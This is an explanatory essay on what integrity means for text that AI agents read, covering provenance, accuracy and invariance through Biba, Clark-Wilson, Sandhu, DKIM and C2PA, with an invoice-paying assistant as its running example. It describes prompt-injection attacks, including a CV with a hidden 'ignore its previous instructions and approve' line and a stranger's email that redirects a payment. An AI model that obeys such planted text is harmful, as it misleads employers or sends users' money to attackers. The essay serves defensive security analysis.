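# What integrity means for text: provenance, accuracy and invariance under attacker influence

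## Text, its sources and the systems that read it

Integrity is one of the three classic goals of information security, along with confidentiality, which concerns who can read information, and availability, which concerns whether people can access it when they need it. Integrity roughly concerns whether information is fit to rely on, which can mean several things. For text that a computer system reads and acts on, three matter most: the text may need a trusted origin, its content may need to be correct, or the system may need to behave the same way whatever text an attacker manages to give it.

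An everyday task shows how these demands differ. A small company has given an AI assistant access to its mailbox and bank account. The bookkeeper types a request to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email, which is for £100.

Provenance is the record of who wrote or changed a text and through what channel it arrived. The email's provenance includes who wrote it. Accuracy is agreement between what a text states and the facts, so the email is accurate only if the company really owes £100. Accuracy also covers agreement between a system's output and its specification. Invariance means that chosen outputs of a system stay the same whatever an attacker writes. Here those outputs are the payee and the amount the assistant pays.

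Provenance, accuracy and invariance are separate properties, and one can hold when another fails. If the supplier's own clerk types £100 when the company owes £80, the text really comes from the supplier but the figure is wrong. A fraudster who sends a word-for-word copy of a correct invoice from a lookalike address gives the right figure under a false origin. Testing invariance means comparing what the assistant does when a stranger also emails the company and only the content of his email changes, while the supplier's email and the bookkeeper's request stay the same. If the assistant makes the same payment whatever the stranger writes, the payment is invariant under his influence. This would be true even if the company owed only £80 and the assistant paid £100 every time.

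### How a model comes to make a payment

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software around the model adds each predicted token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build a reply. The text the model receives before it predicts the first token is the prompt.

By itself, such a model only produces more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools so that it can carry out a task. Tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox or make a bank transfer. A tool call is model output in an agreed format, containing a tool's name and input values. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from.

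For the invoice, the prompt might begin with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools, followed by the bookkeeper's request. The model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the software runs the search and appends the emails it finds to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to the payment tool with the supplier's account and the sum of £100, and the software sends the money. The payment is an effect, meaning an action the system takes on the world. By that point, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the contents of the emails in a single stream.

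David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, because they only predict the next token. The post gives the example of a recruitment system in which the developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line, even though the developer meant the CV only as material to assess.

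As a working description, prompt injection is an attack in which text that the model reads as material for its task steers what the model does. In the invoice case, the attacker needs only the company's email address, not a password or access to the assistant. He might write that the supplier has changed its bank details. He might also send a message under the supplier's name a minute after the real one, because the bookkeeper asked for the *latest* email, which would then be his.

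Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this weakness with one in the older telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier puts prompt injection in the same family as buffer overflows, in which an overlong piece of data turns into computer commands, and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data.

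David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but warns against relying on the comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which passages are data. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but they add the distinction to a technology that has none built in. David C concludes that an agent's designers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which in this case include one that pays out money.

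### A word without an agreed definition

Security researchers have used the word "integrity" for half a century without settling what it means, so the word alone does not identify the property that such an attack violates. Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing* lists eight conditions instead of defining the term. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, reproduces the list after describing the concept as hard to capture and dependent on context. According to the list, data with integrity are precise, accurate, unmodified, consistent, and meaningful and correct. Any changes to them are made only in acceptable ways, and only by authorised people and authorised processes.

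Nobody could enforce all eight meanings of integrity at once. If a bookkeeper corrects the stored copy of an invoice, with permission and for good reason, the copy has been modified only in an acceptable way, but it no longer meets the requirement of being unmodified. The list is more useful as a record of what people have meant by "integrity" than as a set of requirements.

On 25–27 January 1989, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought 66 people together to discuss data integrity. The workshop was prompted by a 1987 paper in which David Clark and David Wilson argued that the military's computer security criteria concentrated on keeping secrets and so neglected the reliable records that businesses mostly need. An older federal glossary defined data integrity as the state in which computerised data match their source documents and have not been exposed to accidental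 or malicious alteration or destruction. Ruthberg and Polk (1989) explain in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* that this definition no longer sufficed because computers now processed and restructured data, and much of what they held had no source document to match.

The organisers circulated a draft definition in advance, written by Robert Courtney, a consultant, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. It became the reference point for what followed. They defined something as having integrity if it meets "an a priori expectation of quality" that is adequate for the circumstance. This can apply to data, software, equipment or people. Quality covers whatever attributes matter for the intended use, commonly accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Courtney also defined integrity more briefly as "freedom from unpleasant surprise".

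Courtney embraced an odd consequence of this, which is that something can have integrity without being of high quality. Suppose the company knows that the supplier always rounds its invoices to the nearest £10 and settles the difference at the end of the year. An invoice for £100 against an exact debt of £98.40 then has integrity, because it is no less accurate than the company expects. The same invoice would lack integrity if it went to a customer who expected exact figures. Courtney and Ware also held that integrity is all or nothing, and that only our confidence in judging it comes in degrees. An airframe either has cracks or doesn't, even if an inspector who has seen only half of it is unsure which.

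The workshop did not accept the draft. The group on operating systems objected that it was too broad to define integrity alongside confidentiality and availability, since one could have expectations of those too. Several participants insisted that integrity has levels. Another group, which Ware himself chaired on the first day, reported its chairman's conclusion that the phrase "a priori expectation" was only confusing the discussion. To get to the rest of its agenda, that group stopped trying to define integrity and agreed instead on a property P, which a thing X has if it satisfies specification Y with probability Z. This left open what Y should be, which was what the participants disagreed about.

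Telecommunications specialists wanted received data to come from "a known class of source, unchanged", to an acceptable degree of confidence. Theirs was the only group to conclude that it needed no major technical advance, but it had also chosen about the narrowest meaning of integrity. That meaning covers whether the £100 invoice came from the supplier unaltered, but not whether the company owes the money.

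The participants agreed on a list of objectives, including authorisation, audit and correspondence with the real world, but Ruthberg and Polk record no consensus on a definition of integrity. They advise authors to say in each paper which definition they are using, which is still good advice.

### Sandhu's five definitions, applied to the invoice

Four years later Ravi Sandhu, a computer scientist who had taken part in the workshop, compared the competing definitions in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (1993). He considers none of them wrong. They differ in how broadly they define the problem, and he orders them from broadest to narrowest.

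**Data quality.** Courtney and Ware's definition comes first because it is the only one with a liveness requirement, which in computer science means roughly that something good will happen. The others have only safety requirements, which mean that something bad will not happen. Suppose the supplier grants the company a £20 credit on Tuesday. The debt is now £80, so the emailed invoice for £100 is wrong even though nobody has changed it. Under this definition, data can lose integrity through neglect, and preserving integrity takes deliberate work, such as asking the supplier for the current balance before paying.

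Sandhu also thinks the disagreement over levels was less deep than it looked, because both sides were concerned with how far the data is from a perfect state that no large system ever reaches. Those who want degrees of integrity measure that distance, while those who want a yes or no ask whether the user can tolerate it. If the exact debt is £98.40, the £100 invoice is off by £1.60, which is acceptable if it is within the tolerance set beforehand. A panel that discussed the paper found a harder problem, which is that the definition is "almost vacuous" without agreed measures of data quality.

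**Improper modification.** In the second definition, from Sandhu and Jajodia's *Integrity Mechanisms in Database Management Systems* (1990), integrity concerns the improper modification of information, where modification includes inserting and deleting as well as changing. This doesn't cover the outdated invoice, since nobody modified it. It does cover the clerk who types £100 for a debt of £80, because the clerk has inserted a wrong figure, even though writing invoices is the clerk's job. Sandhu and Jajodia chose "improper" over the more usual "unauthorised" to include such cases. Sandhu adds that most integrity problems come from authorised people who mean well and are trying to do their work. What counts as improper is a matter of policy, and they say that no general answer exists.

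**Unauthorised modification.** Official security criteria in Europe and Canada in the early 1990s defined integrity more narrowly, as protection against unauthorised modification. On the usual reading, a modification is authorised if the system's reference monitor, the component that checks each access against a table of permissions, allows it. An intruder who gets round the permissions on the mailbox and changes £100 to £1,000 violates integrity, but the careless clerk does not. A prompt injection may not count as a violation either, because the mail server is meant to accept mail from strangers, and the assistant has permission to read the mailbox and make payments. Every step passes the check, yet the money goes to the wrong account. Li and colleagues describe the general problem that access control determines who can access data but not how they use it afterwards.

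**One-way information flow.** The fourth definition comes from a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba. Each piece of data has a label that ranks its integrity, and information may not flow from lower-ranked data to higher-ranked data. If payment orders rank high and mail from strangers ranks low, nothing in a stranger's email may influence a payment order. Sandhu treats this as a special case of the third definition, with a very specific meaning for "unauthorised". He also thinks it covers only a very small part of data integrity.

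**Unmodified data.** The fifth definition, from network security, requires that the data not change, or at least that the recipient be able to detect any change. The invoice passes if the company receives the same figure that left the supplier's mail server. A mistaken invoice or a malicious email can also pass if it arrives as its author sent it.

In the invoice example, the definitions do not catch progressively fewer failures, although their order suggests they would. The table gives the verdicts under four assumptions: the supplier's emails and the company's payment orders carry high integrity labels; strangers, including intruders, carry low ones; the mailbox has ordinary permissions; and the company expects invoices and payments to match what it owes.

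| What happens | Data quality | Improper modification | Unauthorised modification | One-way flow | Unmodified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit cuts the debt to £80; the invoice still reads £100 | violated | intact | intact | intact | intact |
| The supplier's clerk types £100 for a debt of £80 | violated | violated | intact | intact | intact |
| An intruder gets round the permissions and changes £100 to £1,000 | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |
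| A stranger's email leads the assistant to pay £1,000 | violated | violated | intact | violated | intact |
| The bookkeeper, with permission, corrects the stored invoice | intact | intact | intact | intact | violated |

The permission table allows the stranger's email, but Biba's rule forbids it, even though Biba's rule is supposed to be the narrower of the two. The bookkeeper's correction violates only the narrowest definition. Sandhu answers the first point by noting that "unauthorised" is an open term, so an organisation that writes Biba's rule into its permissions will catch the email under the third definition as well. But ordinary mailbox permissions contain no such rule, and someone would have to think of adding it. The order of the definitions shows how broadly each one defines the task of protection, but it is a poor guide to which attacks a given system will stop.

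The definitions are also spread unevenly across the three questions about the invoice. Data quality and improper modification belong mainly with accuracy, since both depend on whether the record is what it ought to be. Data quality fits loosely, because a user may expect anything of data, including a good origin; Ware's group listed "pedigree", meaning where the data came from, as a quality attribute. Unauthorised modification and unmodified data belong with provenance, because they concern who wrote or changed the text, or whether anyone changed it after its author sent it. Biba's definition belongs partly with provenance, because its labels rank sources, and partly with invariance, because its ban on upward flow is a step towards it. The formal version of invariance, noninterference, compares two runs of a system.

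Pfleeger's eight conditions divide similarly between accuracy and provenance. None of them covers what should happen to the payment when a stranger rewrites his email.

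## Provenance: where a text came from

A text has integrity in the sense of trusted origin if it comes from someone the recipient trusts, through channels the recipient also trusts. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls this source integrity, or Biba integrity. It depends on how trustworthy the data's sources and handling procedures are. Shirey distinguishes it from data origin authentication, which only confirms that the source is the one claimed. If a known fraudster emails a company under his own name, the company can be certain who sent the email but still has no reason to trust it. Trusted origin therefore requires both a correct record of who wrote and handled the text and a judgement about whether to trust those people.

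### Biba's rules

Biba turned that judgement into rules that a computer can enforce. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), he divides a system into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as the files that programs read and write. Each subject and object has an integrity level. A person's level reflects how far the organisation trusts them, and a program runs at the lowest level in its user's range that its task allows. An object's level depends on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. A database of transport routes needs a high level if the military's logistics programs rely on it in an emergency, even if it also serves many trivial tasks and everyone may read it.

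An object's level therefore starts out as a measure of its importance. It becomes a limit on where the object's contents can come from because of three rules, which Biba calls the strict integrity policy:

1. A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's.
2. A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is no higher than the subject's.
3. A subject may call another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

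The write rule stops a low-level program from altering a payment order directly. The read rule prevents indirect corruption, where a high-level program reads a tampered file and copies the error into the payment order. Biba modelled both rules on the military's secrecy rules but reversed the directions.

Biba also proves that the rules hold along chains of any length. Suppose a program s reads object a and then writes to object b. The read rule requires level(s) ≤ level(a) and the write rule requires level(b) ≤ level(s), so level(b) ≤ level(a). If another program then moves the information from b to c, the same argument gives level(c) ≤ level(b). Nothing in a high-level object can therefore have passed through a lower one. He warns that this guarantee depends on assigning the levels correctly at the start. The company doesn't control who writes the emails and web pages it receives, so their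 levels have to be based on where they came from.

His low-water mark policy keeps the rules on writing and calling but lets a subject read anything. After each read, the subject's level becomes the lower of its old level and the level of what it read. A third version, the ring policy, also allows any read but leaves the subject's level alone, so the program has to check whether what it reads is sound.

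Suppose the assistant starts at a high level and, before paying the supplier, opens a public web page to check whether today is a bank holiday. The bookkeeper's request, the supplier's email and the payment tool have high levels, while the web page and a folder for draft notes have low ones.

| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request and the supplier's email | allowed | allowed | allowed |
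| Open the web page | refused | allowed; assistant drops to low | allowed; assistant stays high |
| Call the payment tool | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Save a draft note | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Under strict integrity, the assistant can pay but can't find out about the bank holiday. The low-water mark policy lets it read the web page but then blocks the payment, even if the page contained only a list of dates. Biba concedes that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can accidentally lock itself out of files it needs, and the only way to recover is to restart it. For a language model, restarting means using a new prompt that leaves out the web page and anything the model wrote after reading it. The assistant could pay before checking the calendar without breaking the low-water mark policy, but it would then learn about the holiday too late to take it into account.

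The ring policy allows both steps but relies on the program to validate what it reads. Ordinary software that expects a date can check its input in a few lines of code. A language model is much less suited to this because, as David C argues, it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

Sandhu points out another difficulty with Biba's rules. Every program must be able to add to the audit trail, so the trail must have a low integrity level, but its purpose calls for a high one. The assistant's log of what it read and paid would have the same problem.

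### How labels combine

When the assistant assembles a text from several sources, its label has to account for all of them. If the labels are ranked levels, the text gets the lowest level among its sources, so one paragraph from a stranger gives a ten-page report the stranger's level.

Biba's full levels also include compartments, which divide information by subject area, such as logistics or budget control. A combined text keeps only the compartments that its sources share. If the assistant merges a high-level logistics text with a high-level budget text, the result is still high-level but belongs to neither compartment. Under strict integrity, a high-level program that works in either area is not allowed to read it.

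A level does not record whose text went into the mixture. Li and colleagues compare writer labels, which list everyone who may have modified the data, with trust labels, which list everyone who trusts it.

Suppose Ana, the supplier's clerk, writes the invoice, and Ben, a courier, writes the delivery note. The assistant's software joins the two into one payment file without adding any words. At the company, the bookkeeper trusts both writers, the auditor trusts only Ana and the warehouse manager trusts only Ben.

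| Text | Writer label | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Ana | bookkeeper, auditor |
| Delivery note | Ben | bookkeeper, warehouse manager |
| Payment file | Ana, Ben | bookkeeper |

When two texts are combined, the writer label of the result is the union of their writer labels, because anyone who may have affected either text may have affected the result. The trust label is the intersection of their trust labels, because a reader who distrusts either source has reason to distrust the whole. Adding sources therefore lengthens the writer label and shortens the trust label, and both changes indicate lower integrity. An empty writer label means that nobody listed could have tampered with the text, while an empty trust label means that nobody trusts it.

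Anyone who knows which writers each reader trusts can work out the trust label from the writer label. The reverse is impossible, since a text that only the bookkeeper trusts could have come from many different people. Writer labels also stay the same when a reader's trust changes. If the auditor stops trusting Ana, the auditor's name is removed from the invoice's trust label, but the writer label still lists Ana.

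The two kinds of label also differ in how they handle endorsement, the deliberate relabelling of untrusted data as trusted, usually after a check. With trust labels, the system can restrict people to adding their own names, so the warehouse manager could endorse the invoice for himself but not for the auditor. Li and colleagues find no such safeguard with writer labels, because nothing connects the person who authorises the endorsement with the names on the label. Neither kind helps if someone with the authority to endorse a text does so wrongly.

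The decentralised label model, by Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, records lists of who could have modified a text and who believes each list. If the bookkeeper believes that only Ana and Ben could have modified a text, and the auditor believes that only Ana could have, Ana is the only writer who fits both beliefs. Combining beliefs about the same text therefore shortens the list of possible writers, while joining two texts lengthens it. However, Li and colleagues conclude that trust labels seem to be enough for integrity in practice.

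### Exact words and correct attribution

*An Overview of Computer Security* (Bishop, 2004) distinguishes data integrity, which concerns the content of information, from origin integrity, which concerns its source. In Bishop's example, a newspaper prints information leaked from the White House but attributes it to the wrong source. The newspaper preserves data integrity because it prints the information as received, but it violates origin integrity.

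This works if the text in question is only the leaked information, but a newspaper usually prints the attribution as part of the article. Suppose the article reads, "A Treasury official said that tariffs will rise," when no Treasury official said so. Readers correctly believe that the sentence comes from the newspaper, but the sentence is inaccurate. The same mistake gives the leaked words a false origin. We therefore have to decide which piece of text a label covers before we can say whether the label gives the correct origin.

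In Bishop's example, the newspaper prints the exact words but attributes them to the wrong source. The case is less clear-cut when the name is right but the words are altered. If the newspaper names the right official but changes "may rise" to "will rise", the official is still the source of the story but no longer of the words. Shirey notes that nobody can verify the origin of data that someone has altered. A false attribution can leave the words intact, but changing the words also makes the attribution partly wrong.

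### What DKIM and Content Credentials attest

Anyone can type a false name at the top of an email. In *Provenance Threat Modeling* (2017), Hambolu, Yu and colleagues warn that attackers can also forge or alter a stored provenance record, and that insiders may have financial reasons to do so. The record itself therefore needs protection, which they call "provenance of provenance". One of their remedies is a digital signature, a value calculated from the data and a key that only the signer knows.

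DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is an internet standard for digitally signing email. The sender's mail server calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message body and selected header fields, such as the sender and date. It signs the result with a private key and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the message. The recipient's server looks up the domain's public key and uses it to check the signature against the message.

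According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), a valid signature shows that the hashed content has not changed since it was signed. It also means that the signing domain accepts some responsibility for the message. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail*, Hansen describes this more narrowly as responsibility for transmitting the message.

The signer can be the author's employer, a relay or a mailing list instead of the author, and its domain need not match the address in the "From" line. Crocker and colleagues say they do not intend DKIM to provide strong cryptographic proof of authorship or contents. A signature from the supplier's domain therefore ties the invoice to that domain, but not to Ana. A fraudster who owns a lookalike domain can also send emails from it with valid signatures.

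Even a signature from the right domain can mislead. An optional setting makes the signature cover only the first part of the message body, so that it stays valid when a mailing list adds text at the end. An attacker can exploit this setting to append text, and the recipient may see only that text. Crocker and colleagues advise signers to be extremely wary of the setting.

Signatures also remain valid after replay, in which a spammer sends one message through a reputable provider to get it signed and then resends it to many people. Someone who obtained last month's £100 invoice could resend it in the same way, and it would arrive as the latest email with a genuine signature as long as the supplier's key was still valid. Crocker and colleagues also note that a signed message may contain false statements.

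Content Credentials do a similar job for published material such as images, recordings and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025) describes a Content Credential as a record of an asset's provenance that is cryptographically linked to the asset. Checking it shows whether the record belongs to that asset, is correctly formed and is free from tampering. C2PA explicitly does not judge whether the provenance information is true.

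The record may also be incomplete. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, encourages software developers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included. Someone may also edit an asset without updating its credential. A later signer can add a new credential, and C2PA holds that people can then still trust the asset based on who that signer is. They are then relying on the signer's reputation, because the record no longer shows everything that happened to the asset.

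Content Credentials were difficult to add to plain text because it has no obvious place to put them. Earlier C2PA guidance listed text as a format that does not support embedding, so publishers had to store its credentials separately. Version 2.4 of the specification defines three ways to embed them, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One uses invisible characters that remain when the text is copied and pasted, another uses a comment block in the file, and the third uses the HTML of a web page. However, a copied credential is not necessarily valid for the copied text. If someone copies half an article along with its invisible characters, the credential still belongs to the whole article.

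### Quotation, forwarding and other mixed texts

A signature or label is easiest to interpret when only one person has written or edited the text, which is often not the case.

Suppose the supplier writes, "Please pay £100 unless you have received our credit note," and a colleague quotes only "Please pay £100" to the bookkeeper. Every quoted word is the supplier's, but the colleague has changed the instruction by choosing where to stop, so he belongs in the writer label. In software, an untrusted value can similarly influence a trusted one without being copied. Li and colleagues give the example of a trusted variable that starts as false and is set to true if an untrusted variable is true. The two variables always end up equal, so their compiler rejects the program.

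Forwarding a text can make its origin less certain even when the words stay the same. If a mail server relays an email unchanged, the original signature normally remains valid. But when a person forwards an email, their mail program usually creates a new message with the old one as text inside it. The new signature covers what the forwarder sent, and the forwarder could have changed £100 to £1,000 first. The writer label lists everyone who *may* have modified the text, so it must include everyone who forwarded the invoice this way, even if they typed nothing.

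A translator chooses almost every word, so a translation cannot meet a requirement that the text stay unmodified. Preserving the meaning may even require changes. A German supplier who writes "1.000 EUR" means a thousand euros, but if the translator leaves the figure as it is, an English reader may take it for one euro. Because the demand still comes from the supplier, a record with only one author field cannot describe the translated text properly. Hambolu and colleagues cite a broader definition of provenance from the web standards body W3C, which covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing something and so can include both supplier and translator.

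If a language model writes a summary, the model has to count as a writer too. Even if it reads only the supplier's email, it may get the amount wrong or add a sentence that the supplier never wrote. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out that a program can introduce low-integrity information without reading any. Li and colleagues suggest labelling everything that untrusted code returns as tainted by that code's authority. On the same principle, the label on a summary of the supplier's email should list both the supplier and the model as writers. Everyone whose writing helped to train the model may also have influenced the summary, but listing them would add the same names to every summary by that model, so readers would learn nothing about this one.

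A single web page can contain text from both trusted and untrusted writers. Suppose the supplier's help page allows comments, and a stranger posts, "We have changed our bank details." If the company labels text by its domain, the comment gets the same label as the supplier's own words, because the domain identifies the channel but not the writer. The company should treat the whole page as untrusted input unless it can label the comments separately, since an attacker can write part of the page.

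### How finely provenance survives rewriting

Labelling the comments separately follows from a more general requirement in Biba's MITRE report that enforcement be as fine-grained as the policy. If a policy protects parts of a file, a mechanism that can only allow or refuse access to the whole file cannot enforce it. The supplier's website may well store comments apart from its own text, so it could label them separately. But those boundaries are lost once a model has read the whole page and rewritten it. The rewritten text needs new labels, which could apply to the whole document, each sentence or each word.

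Software can always label a whole document, because it knows which texts it put in the prompt and can label the output with all their writers and the model. This label omits none of those writers, but it may include many who had no real effect on the output. Biba describes a variant of the low-water mark policy in which objects also drop in level when lower-level programs write to them. He expects careless use to reduce everything to the lowest level, and the policy makes improper changes to objects visible but does not prevent them. Similarly, an assistant that summarises a day's emails would give its summary the level of the least trustworthy email.

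Software can label each sentence separately if it controls what the model reads. It can run the model on one email at a time, then join the results with ordinary code. The writer label for the sentence about the invoice then lists only the supplier and the model, because the stranger's email was not in the prompt that produced it. But the model cannot compare the emails this way, for example to notice that one corrects another. If the model instead reads all of them together and cites a source after each sentence, the citations are much weaker evidence of where each sentence came from, because the model generates them and the stranger's email may have influenced them.

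The provenance of individual words is harder still to establish. A program can check whether the account number in a summary appears in the supplier's email, which would rule out a number the attacker invented. But suppose the supplier's email warns that the account ending in 1111 has closed and asks for payment to the one ending in 2222. If the attacker's email steers the model towards the first account, the number passes the check because it appears in the supplier's email, even though the attacker determined which of the two numbers the model chose.

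Biba also describes an audit policy, which only records how far low-level information may have spread. He notes that a trace of the data a program used could make that record more precise. A trace helps less with a language model, which generally computes each token from all the text before it, so the trace would list the whole prompt. To guarantee that a label includes every possible influence, the software has to separate the sources before the model reads them. It can also use ordinary code instead of the model to copy details that must keep an exact origin, such as an account number, from a fixed field in the supplier's invoice.

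## Accuracy: whether a text is correct

A company can know who wrote an invoice and still not know whether the sum on it is right. Integrity in the sense of accuracy means that the content is correct. This can mean that the text agrees with the facts, that it matches a specification, or that its parts agree with one another.

Suppose the supplier's invoice lists ten boxes of paper at £10 each and a total of £100, but only eight boxes arrived. The invoice is internally consistent, because ten times £10 is £100, but it is factually wrong, because the company owes £80. If the assistant's specification is to pay the total on the latest invoice, a payment of £100 meets it. An assistant that misread the total and paid £80 would pay what the company owes but would not meet the specification.

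### Checking records against the world

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper includes an integrity model that divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items are records that the system must keep valid, such as a company's ledger. Unconstrained data items are untrusted data, such as incoming email. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items, and an integrity verification procedure must periodically test whether those items are valid. Security specialists met in October 1987 to test the model, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) contains their findings and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

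If the records start out valid, and every transformation procedure turns valid records into valid records, then by induction they stay valid after any number of changes. The verification procedure confirms that the records start out valid. Clark and Wilson point out that one could instead start with an empty database, which has no data to be corrupt. They want the procedure mainly as a cross-check, because in practice nobody fully trusts the rest of the method, just as businesses with good daily controls still balance their books once a year.

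One working group split verification into a test of internal consistency and a test against the real world. For a stock system, the internal test checks that the figures in the computer balance, while the real-world test involves counting what is in the storeroom bins. Clark and Wilson agree that a serious cross-check needs both. They admit that their paper did not discuss the real-world test, which is hard to treat formally because it happens outside the computer.

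No check inside the computer can replace counting the boxes. The company's computer could hold identical records on two different days: an order, an invoice and a delivery note, each for ten boxes. The shelf might hold ten boxes on the first day but only eight on the second, because the driver left two at the wrong address. A program that reads only the records has the same input on both days, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong on one of them. Adding a barcode scan to the records would help, but only because someone had pointed a scanner at the boxes.

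A count also goes out of date. The workshop's auditing group thought that data become more questionable the longer it has been since they were last checked, and suggested stamping each item with the time of its last check.

The company also has to decide how much of the world to check. The working group calls this a "reality domain". If the domain is a single typist, the test is whether she typed what was on the paper, even if the paper was wrong. A bank's deposit system may have a domain that includes all the tellers and several departments, so the test is whether customers' accounts are correct. An invoice can likewise copy the order form accurately but misstate what the company owes.

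Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duties to keep records consistent with reality between counts. In a purchase, one person requests the goods, another issues the order, a third confirms that the goods arrived and a fourth authorises payment. The £100 invoice is then checked against a receipt for eight boxes before payment. Someone who did all four jobs could make the records agree with each other even though the shelf was still two boxes short.

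The working group considered separation weak when a second person repeats the first person's task, and strong when the two reach the result by independent routes. Two clerks who type from the same wrong invoice will agree with each other, but a clerk's entry from that invoice probably won't match a warehouse worker's count of the boxes.

Clark and Wilson give weather and election forecasts as examples of statements that nobody can check against reality until the event happens. They suggest that this may be a limit of their model.

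### Authentic, reliable and accurate records

Archivists often cannot check a record against the world, because the events are long past. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, and InterPARES, the electronic records research project she led, therefore distinguish three qualities. A record is authentic if its apparent origin is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if it can stand for the facts it concerns, which archivists judge by how complete its form is and how much control its makers had over its production. It is accurate if its content is correct.

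Authenticity belongs with provenance, but reliability doesn't exactly match any of the senses of integrity discussed so far. Suppose the supplier's rules require a named clerk to prepare each invoice from a signed delivery note, with a number, a date and itemised lines. An invoice made this way is reliable, but it is still inaccurate if the packer who signed the note miscounted. A note on the back of an envelope saying "they owe us £80" is accurate but unreliable, because nothing about how it was made gives a stranger reason to believe it.

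Reliability gives a reason to expect accuracy when nobody can recheck the facts. Like separation of duties, it rests on a controlled procedure. By this standard, even an error-free summary from a language model is a weak record unless the company can say which model wrote it, which texts the model used, and who checked it.

### Correctness against a specification

Agreement with a specification has an exact definition. Li and colleagues write π for the specification of a computational problem and π(x) for the output it requires on input x. A deterministic program f is correct if

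f(x) = π(x) for every x.

An output is correct if the equation holds for that one x. A program that always answers "£100" gives a correct output for an invoice that totals £100, but it is not a correct program. Testing a program on a thousand invoices can establish only that those thousand outputs are correct. To show that it is correct for every x, someone has to prove that it meets its specification. The alternative is a correctness checker, a second program that verifies each output as it appears. Li and colleagues note that neither method is widely used because of the resources they require.

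The definition also requires someone to write π down. That is easy for "add up the lines of the invoice". It is much harder for "summarise this email", because many summaries would be acceptable. Instead of giving a single required output, a specification could list conditions that every acceptable summary meets, such as containing no figure that isn't in the email. A program that met those conditions might still write a poor summary.

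A correct program also inherits the errors in its input. If x is the invoice for ten boxes but only eight arrived, the specification gives £100, and a correct program pays £20 too much. The company can rewrite the specification to take the warehouse's receipt as a further input and pay only for the boxes received. The payment is then £80, provided the warehouse counted correctly.

### Data invariants

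Even when nobody can specify everything a program should do, it may be possible to state conditions it must never break. A data invariant is a condition on data that one run of a program must preserve, such as "the balance is never negative". *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) defines several kinds. In its notation, m is the program's memory at the start, which gives every variable a value, m′ is its memory at the end, and m(e) is the value of an expression e in memory m.

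**Value invariants.** A program satisfies the value invariant e if m(e) = m′(e) for every starting memory from which it finishes. The simplest example, x = x′, requires x to end with its starting value, although the program may change it in between. The expression x + y allows both variables to change as long as their final sum equals their starting sum, which suits a transfer between two of the company's own accounts.

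A predicate φ is a condition that is either true or false of a memory. A program satisfies the **predicate invariant** φ if, whenever φ is true of the starting memory m, it is also true of the final memory m′. For example, if φ is x > 0 and x starts out positive, it must end positive. If x starts at −5, it may end with any value. Clark and Wilson's transformation procedures satisfy an invariant of this form because they keep valid records valid but guarantee nothing about records that were already wrong.

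Neither kind can express the other. Suppose some value invariant e had the same effect as the predicate invariant x > 0. The predicate invariant allows a program to raise x from −5 to 5, so e must have the same value in both cases. But equality is symmetric, so e would also allow a program to lower x from 5 to −5, which the predicate invariant forbids.

No predicate φ can have the same effect as x = x′. To forbid a change from 1 to 2, φ must be true at 1 and false at 2. To forbid a change from 2 to 1, φ must be true at 2 and false at 1, which contradicts the first requirement. As Birgisson and colleagues explain, a predicate depends only on the current memory, so to enforce x = x′ with one, the program would have to keep a copy of the starting value until the end.

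Their solution is the generalised invariant, a triple (e₁, e₂, P). The program evaluates e₁ at the start and e₂ at the end, and the relation P must hold between the two results, written P(m(e₁), m′(e₂)). The first four rows of the table are their examples, and the last applies the same form to the invoice.

| Requirement | e₁ | e₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| x keeps its value | x | x | = |
| If x starts positive, it ends positive | x > 0 | x > 0 | ⇒ |
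| x increases | x | x | < |
| x ends at 5 only if it started at 5 | x = 5 | x = 5 | ⇐ |
| The balance falls by exactly £100 | balance − 100 | balance | = |

Correctness against a specification fits the same form if e₁ is π(x), e₂ is the program's output and P is equality. Li and colleagues listed program correctness and data invariants as separate categories of integrity, but Birgisson and colleagues show that correctness includes the invariants as special cases. Even the most general triple refers only to the program's memory, so it can refer to a variable called "boxes received", which someone has filled in, but not to the boxes themselves.

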